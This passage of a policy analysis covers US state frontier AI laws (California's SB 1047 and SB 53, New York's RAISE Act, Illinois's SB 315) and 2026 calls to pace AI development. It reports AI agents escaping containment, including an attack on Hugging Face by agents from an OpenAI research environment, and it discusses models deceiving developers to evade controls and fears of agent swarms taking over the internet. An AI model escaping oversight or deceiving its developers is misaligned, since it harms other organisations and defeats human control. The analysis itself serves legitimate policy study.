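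Forbidding all changes would lock in tests and safeguards that soon go out of date. A legislature could instead let companies change their methods freely but require the regulator's consent before they raise a threshold or drop a condition for withholding a model. The regulator would then have to recognise which changes weakened a company's commitments. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, and described the change as a minor revision.

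## California: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a law

California's legislature first passed a bill, SB 1047, with a safety duty that a company could not loosen by editing its own policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The same day he announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their report came out in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies far more on policies that companies write themselves. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

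### The 2024 bill

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computation thresholds, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models.

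Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The most disputed requirement was the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. This did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves.

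Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

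A court would have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Common practice among developers would therefore have counted as evidence, but a developer could not have escaped liability simply by following it.

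Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill also required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had duties, such as identifying any customer who bought enough to train a covered model.

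### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. He had a point, since leading developers had promised in Seoul that May to hold back models that were too dangerous. Under that promise, developers would judge the danger themselves, but SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General challenge their judgment in court. A company could therefore sincerely make the promise and still oppose the bill.

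Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among the opponents. The company argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain. Support for the bill did not follow the usual political lines either. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Elon Musk supported the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat like Wiener, criticised it as a threat to innovation.

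Experts were also divided. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a joint letter supporting the bill, which they called the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and she expected the shutdown duty to discourage people from building on openly released models. Li favoured governing AI, so she disagreed with the letter's signatories mainly about who should be responsible for misuse and how much the rules would burden researchers and small companies.

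Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener about the risk. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote in his veto message, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

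His objection about small models has some merit, since a small program trained only on biological data could be dangerous. His objection about settings is weaker for the harms in this bill. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework tutor. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that nobody could make users obey limits on use, let alone the systems themselves, so developers had to take precautions during development.

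### The expert report

Newsom asked three people to lead the new work: Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results. One of the three leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047, but Bengio and Lessig, who had supported it, reviewed the draft. The group published the draft in March 2025 with a feedback form and received more than 60 responses. Universities, companies and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. In the final version, the group summarises the criticism without naming anyone and acknowledges that it disagreed with much of it.

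The group based its account of the risks on the International AI Safety Report, to which Rishi Bommasani had also contributed. Tobacco and oil companies had misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did, and the group cited this as a reason to have outsiders check what companies claim. Some commenters objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than those industries did. The group replied in the final text that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. It cited seat belt requirements as an example of successful regulation. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959 and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in 1984 most Americans still opposed laws making people wear them. Bommasani and colleagues think there is much less time to debate rules for AI.

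They were also more cautious about the evidence than the supporters of SB 1047 had been. Experts still disagreed about whether the gravest harms were months or decades away. The group therefore recommended policies that would produce evidence, under the motto "trust but verify":

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose how they acquire data, how they manage safety and security, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers had scored an average of 31 per cent for their risk mitigations and 15 per cent for the effects of their models in use.
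- **Outside evaluation.** Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers who find a flaw risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. The group favoured a legal "safe harbor" for them, like the one that protects people who test software security.
- **Whistleblowers.** Existing laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. But a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so the group suggested that protection might extend to such cases.
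- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report harm, and users should be able to. The list of reportable events should start narrow, because a flood of trivial reports would hide the important ones. Agencies could then have the power to extend it.
- **Thresholds.** Training computation is useful as a cheap first filter but should not be the only test. The group also advised against general measures of company size, since a small firm can build an influential model, and wanted regulators to be able to change both the numbers and the measures.

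Some critics call this approach "transparency washing", because publishing information about a danger does not remove it. The group accepted that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, but answered that public information lets journalists, researchers and governments press for it. It also argued that AI companies disclosed so little that they could reveal much more with almost no harm to their trade secrets or security. These are good reasons to start with disclosure, but they do not establish that disclosure is enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it.

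Bommasani and colleagues declined to argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation", but SB 53's supporters presented the bill as putting the group's work into law. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, announced that the July amendments would "codify" the recommendations, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* used similar terms. The report is good authority for requiring disclosure, but it did not recommend any of the numbers that legislators had to choose.

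### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
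|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
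| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause names only large developers. Employees of either kind of developer can sue over retaliation.

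The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but a company has to explain its approach to each and follow what it wrote. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may not learn that a company has relaxed a condition until after the model is released.

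Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, except that a 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped containment and attacked other companies' systems may fall outside this definition because nobody was physically hurt. SB 1047 would have required developers to report stolen weights or failures of safety controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred.

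The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer on an unrelated team who comes across the same danger is protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

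Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty. The law overrides local rules on the same subject adopted in 2025 or later, and federal law overrides it where the two conflict. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal standard is at least as strict.

### Which recommendations survived

The law's opening findings repeat several sentences from the expert report almost word for word. One of the report's principles named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. The corresponding finding in SB 53 uses the same wording but leaves out third-party evaluations. The law's duties also follow the report only in part.

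| What Bommasani and colleagues favoured | What became of it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety and security practices | A duty for large developers |
| Disclosing how rigorous and independent outside tests were | Softened to a summary of how far outsiders took part |
| Disclosing data sources and effects in use | Left out, though an earlier California law covers training data |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Left out |
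| Protecting whistleblowers | A duty, limited to certain employees |
| Mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | A duty for developers and a channel for the public, but no power for the agency to widen the definition |
| Several measures for deciding who is covered, which regulators can update | Softened to computation and revenue, which only the Legislature can change |

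Some of these provisions were stronger in the July version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That version required companies to publish how much access outside evaluators had before release and what restrictions the company placed on them. It also let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final text, the Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommendations once a year, which is slow for a field where a threshold can be out of date within months.

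The revenue threshold goes against the report's general advice on company size, although the report also accepted that a revenue exemption can make sense if it is meant to spare start-ups. SB 53 has that purpose, since its findings mention "smaller companies behind the frontier". But the exemption also benefits companies at the frontier that have little revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing on sale yet could train the most powerful model in the world and still have to produce only the basic report.

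The law is also open to the main objection in Newsom's veto message. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 1047 and puts its heavier duties on even fewer companies. The Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future, but left them for later legislation. The biggest change was a lighter burden on the companies covered, with no shutdown duty, no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model and no special liability for harm. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener ended one message announcing the July amendments with the words "No liability". This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to the bill's fate than the threshold did. The expert report then gave Newsom and the Legislature a respectable basis for a lighter law.

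### The audit clause

When the committee took up SB 53 on 16 July 2025, it added an audit requirement. From 2030, a third party would check each year whether a large developer had complied with its own safety protocol. The committee's staff wrote that this requirement would implement the working group's recommendation to use third-party assessments.

This was a loose reading of the report. The group had endorsed independent checks on companies' claims, but its detailed proposals were about letting many outside researchers look for flaws in the models themselves. A compliance auditor instead checks whether a company followed its own protocol. If the protocol requires only two brief tests for biological risk, a company that runs both passes the audit, even if the tests would miss a serious danger.

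Amendments of 5 September removed the clause. Because the bill had changed so much since July, the Assembly sent it back to the committee for a hearing on 11 September, with two witnesses per side and two minutes per witness, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The staff analysis for that hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removing whistleblower protection for contractors, and keeping assessments of internal use confidential.

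A shortage of auditors does little to explain the removal, since the 2030 start date already allowed for it. Outside audits were also among the most popular measures in the expert surveys, but that support didn't settle who would do the audits, what standard they would use or who would pay, and companies can object most easily on those points. A separate bill in the same session would set up a state commission on AI standards and define who counts as an AI auditor, according to a California Assembly analysis.

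### Company support and the first year

By the September hearing, Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. Anthropic had written only a hedged letter about SB 1047 but openly supported SB 53, its successor, which mostly required things that Anthropic already did. Its support shows that a leading developer could accept a legal duty to publish and follow a framework, but is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted the stricter duties in SB 1047.

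The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before Wiener added the main transparency duties. The vote on the finished bill was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that Newsom then presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its effect on the largest companies is hard to see from outside, because most of them had published a framework before the law required one. In its findings, the Legislature described such frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" but said that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. The clearest change so far is that Anthropic can face a legal penalty for breaking its compliance framework, which was never true of its voluntary policy.

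The first official figures are due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly summaries of incidents, without company names, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that people often fail to report even when a law requires it, as has happened with bad reactions to vaccines. If the first summary lists few incidents or none, outsiders will struggle to tell whether 2026 was a safe year, the definition of an incident was too narrow, or a company failed to report something.

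## New York, Illinois and the pattern across nine frameworks

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than SB 53, but by spring 2026, after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, most of its text came from the California law. Illinois also borrowed from California but added a mandatory outside audit. How the texts came to match matters because some lawyers and policy analysts now describe a consensus on how to regulate frontier AI.

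### What happened to New York's bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the text that Gounardes introduced in March 2025, and the version that passed in June has the same title. The Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the amendment that replaced it in March 2026.

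| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | No provision | No provision |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
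| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | The same | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | The same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
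| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

Legislators themselves removed the audits and the whistleblower section before the June vote. CSIS says the audits were dropped because of fierce opposition. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores recalled sending drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill. Some responded in detail, but others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, gave no comments and later paid for campaigns against the bill.

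The remaining changes came from negotiations with the governor. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will soon amend it. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's whole text with SB 53, with minimal changes. Lapowsky relied on anonymous sources, but the final text supports their account. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

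That objection has some force against the release ban, because there is no agreed way to measure an unreasonable risk. It does not explain why the maximum fines fell by 90 per cent, since a $10 million limit is as specific as a $1 million one.

Several industry groups had wanted such a change. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State (2025) that New York should match the framework "already more or less agreed to" in California. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the negotiators felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach to incident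 reporting.

None of this proves that lobbying changed Hochul's mind. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and Bores himself had co-hosted a fundraiser that brought her campaign nearly $250,000. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording.

The sponsors won back some provisions. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the final law requires developers to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that companies must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and the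 large developers will pay its costs. Unlike New York's law, California's counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk.

The faster deadline now applies to fewer events, however. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report stolen weights as soon as the theft showed a higher risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, it can wait until someone is hurt. (A developer must still report a model that deceives it in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.)

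A state gains less by copying a disclosure law than by copying most other laws. A copied privacy law, for example, would have given New Yorkers rights they lacked. But SB 53 already required the large developers to publish their frameworks, which New Yorkers could read. Lapowsky points out that the main gain from copying SB 53 is a second attorney general who can bring cases.

### The audit in Illinois

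Illinois legislators considered at least four frontier AI bills in 2026, which used similar provisions for very different purposes. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. California requires developers to publish a framework, whereas this bill would have made publication a condition of immunity. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined outside audits with rules for chatbots.

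The bill that became law was SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classes its sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan" and records that it completed passage on 29 May. Engine reported that OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that year, but the endorsement is hard to interpret without knowing which bill it was, because a company could have backed the liability shield and opposed the audits.

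Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended act, so California's is still the only one of the three in force. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, some duties, including the audit, start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text from before final passage, sets out how the audit works:

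- A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety.
- The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
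- The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Like the audit that California dropped, this audit covers only compliance, so the auditor does not have to test any model, and a company with a weak framework can pass. It would still catch a company that skipped a promised test or never gave its safety staff the powers it had described. Outsiders can't easily discover these failures from what the company publishes.

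Illinois also does not specify who accredits the auditors, which mattered a great deal to the experts in the thresholds survey, and it creates no register or licence for them. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not depend on the result.

The whistleblower section closely follows California's, including the narrow group of employees it protects. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. A federal rule that covered only incident reports would not exempt a company from the Illinois audit, though Congress could still override the state law.

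### Nine frameworks compared

In an analysis that covers developments up to June 2026, CSIS compared six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. All nine include a written safety framework, publication of at least part of it, an assessment of the risks and measures to reduce them. Nearly all also require security for the model.

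They differ much more in scope. In this table, the rows for California, New York and Illinois come from the text of the bills, and the figures for Michigan and Massachusetts come from CSIS.

| Framework | Coverage of the main duties | Size of harm | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million per model | Mass casualties or $500 million | 72 hours | Yearly audit |
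| California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Over 50 people or $1 billion | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Disclosure only |
| New York RAISE (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Massachusetts S 2630 (a bill) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Disclosure only |
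| Michigan HB 4668 (a bill) | Over $5 million on one model and $100 million in a year | 100 people or $1 billion | Up to the developer | Audit |
| EU code (in use) | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | No single figure | 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

The Seoul commitments leave the thresholds to each company. CSIS rates them and Anthropic's proposal as the lightest of the nine.

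Some of CSIS's details don't match the bills. It gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but the engrossed text sets 72 hours. It also warns that auditors in Illinois could face penalties, which might discourage independent researchers from doing audits, but the penalty clause in that text applies only to large developers.

The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Every American bill covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 added loss of control, and Massachusetts, Illinois and New York followed. Only the EU code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

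The American figures of 50 to 100 deaths define which risks a company must plan for, while the European list, on which a single death counts, defines which incidents it must report. CSIS contrasts the two, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The American laws have their own lists of reportable incidents, which include loss of control that injures one person.

The difference in computation thresholds matters more. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen others fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS infers that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That list is probably incomplete, because Anthropic already has a compliance framework for its statutory duties. If a specialist think tank can't tell from outside which companies a law covers, the public presumably can't either.

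The nine frameworks also agree less on the four elements than they appear to, especially on measures to reduce risk. New York's June text required a company to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law requires it to describe how it handles "applying mitigations", and then to do what it described. A comparison of this kind counts both versions as requiring mitigation, but only the June text would have let a court find a company's safeguards too weak.

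### One agreement, counted several times

CSIS explains the resemblance as "coevolution", in which the same people worked on many of the texts at once. Bengio supported SB 1047 and began chairing a working group on the EU code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote California's expert report. Many of the same advocacy groups took part in Europe and in the states, some with money from the same philanthropists. State legislators also coordinated their bills. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the same few commented everywhere. The 10²⁶ threshold came from President Biden's 2023 order.

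CSIS also suspects a "lock-in effect" after SB 53 passed, because legislators in New York and Massachusetts then moved quickly towards its text. Similarities in wording support this. The San Francisco Public Press found that the passages New York took from California are about 95 per cent identical to the original. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words, including "theft by false pretense". New York's legislature also adopted California's finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice.

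The state laws can't each be counted as separate evidence that their shared rules are right, because the legislatures didn't all choose those rules independently. The clause on stolen weights is an example. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a last-minute amendment to California's SB 53 limited the reporting duty to thefts that cause death or injury. Gounardes's office considered this a loophole and wrote New York's bill to avoid it. New York first passed the bill without the limit, but the governor's negotiators then brought in California's wording. Illinois has adopted the same limit.

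Copying a law can still be reasonable. A company that operates in every state can comply with one set of definitions more cheaply than with three, and a small legislative staff may sensibly borrow a text that has already passed despite lobbying in another state. But these reasons would apply almost as well to a mediocre law. The matching texts are good evidence that companies can tolerate the four elements and that legislators of both parties will vote for them, but much weaker evidence that the elements prevent catastrophes.

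The departures from the template are more informative, because someone had to argue for each one. New York's sponsors insisted on the 72-hour deadline. Bores said New York had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Illinois then adopted the deadline, along with New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations and its charge on developers to cover the regulator's costs. CSIS observes that bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they advance, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act did. Illinois is an exception, and its example could spread as California's did.

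How the laws work in practice would be better evidence than their wording, but it will be hard to interpret. California's first summary of incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The same companies will report to all three states, so one serious incident could appear in three official summaries. Because the summaries omit company names, readers may not be able to tell that it is the same incident.

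### Whether the baseline is enough

Those who see the three laws as a workable baseline point to their reach. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the laws "essentially a national framework". Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it gives companies clearer expectations across state lines. But other business lawyers still describe an "emerging patchwork" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the Illinois audit is a good example.

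CSIS regards the state laws as an asset the federal government could build on, but calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator. It notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict the release of Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. Another company might have sold the model to anyone who wanted it. In June 2026 the federal government issued an export control order barring non-US citizens from using Mythos, but this was an emergency use of a trade power and gave other developers no standard to follow.

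The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the central objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

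ARI is right about the three state laws. They require a company to write a framework, publish it, follow it and avoid misleading people about it, but no clause lets an official reject a framework because it is too weak. ARI's claim is too broad if it includes Europe, where Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. The state laws leave other legal duties in place, so victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence where ordinary law allows it. That would give companies some reason to take adequate care, though a court would usually rule only after the harm.

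The omission was deliberate. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act both had a test of reasonable risk, and the two governors refused to accept them. A defender of the baseline can answer that nobody can yet define what such a test requires. In the 2024 survey on thresholds, experts agreed that it was unclear which safeguards were adequate for which capabilities. A company facing a fine of $30 million could reasonably want to know in advance what "unreasonable" meant, and a judge would have had little basis for deciding.

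This is a good argument against leaving the whole question to a court, but it does not show that a law must accept whatever a company writes. Legislators could let a regulator set minimum safeguards for one well-understood danger, such as theft of model weights, and add others as knowledge improves. Under a similar federal proposal from ARI, developers would advise on the standards, but a government agency would set and enforce them. Models would have to pass an evaluation before release, and the law would set a procedure for restricting dangerous ones.

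ARI also wants independent checks, but disagrees with Illinois about who should do them at first. It thinks there is no private market for this work yet, so the government should do the checks itself and gradually hand them over to private firms it has approved. Illinois has instead given private auditors until January 2028 to get ready.

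## Calls to slow development, and two lawsuits

The three state laws regulate what developers write, publish and report, but not how fast they improve their models. During 2026 many people inside the companies came to see that speed as a danger in itself and began to discuss "pacing", which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. A promise to slow down makes most sense if competitors make it together, but competitors who do so run a serious legal risk in the United States.

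### What the employees asked for in July

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and governments, companies and society may need "the option to buy time". But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace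 the frontier".

They don't ask anyone to slow down. The tools might include a way to check how much computation a rival's data centre is using for training, or a procedure for deciding when a slowdown should start and end. A government could fund all of these tools and never use them.

People with quite different aims could sign such a request, as their published comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and presumably wants governments to use the tools soon. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He would also like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate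 about how they introduce it. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, wants time to understand how AI changes society.

A legislator could reasonably cite the statement in support of a spending bill, because it names the US government as the actor and describes a task that an agency could start on. It is poor evidence for a bill that limits the pace of AI development, since a signatory may think it is too early for such a limit. Press reports have blurred this difference. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, described the signatories as calling for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

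### What the company heads agreed to in September

The same month, hundreds of AI agents got out of a research environment at OpenAI and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the threat AI poses to humanity. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down.

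Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that he thought agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their safety was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he argued that researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

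His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
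3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

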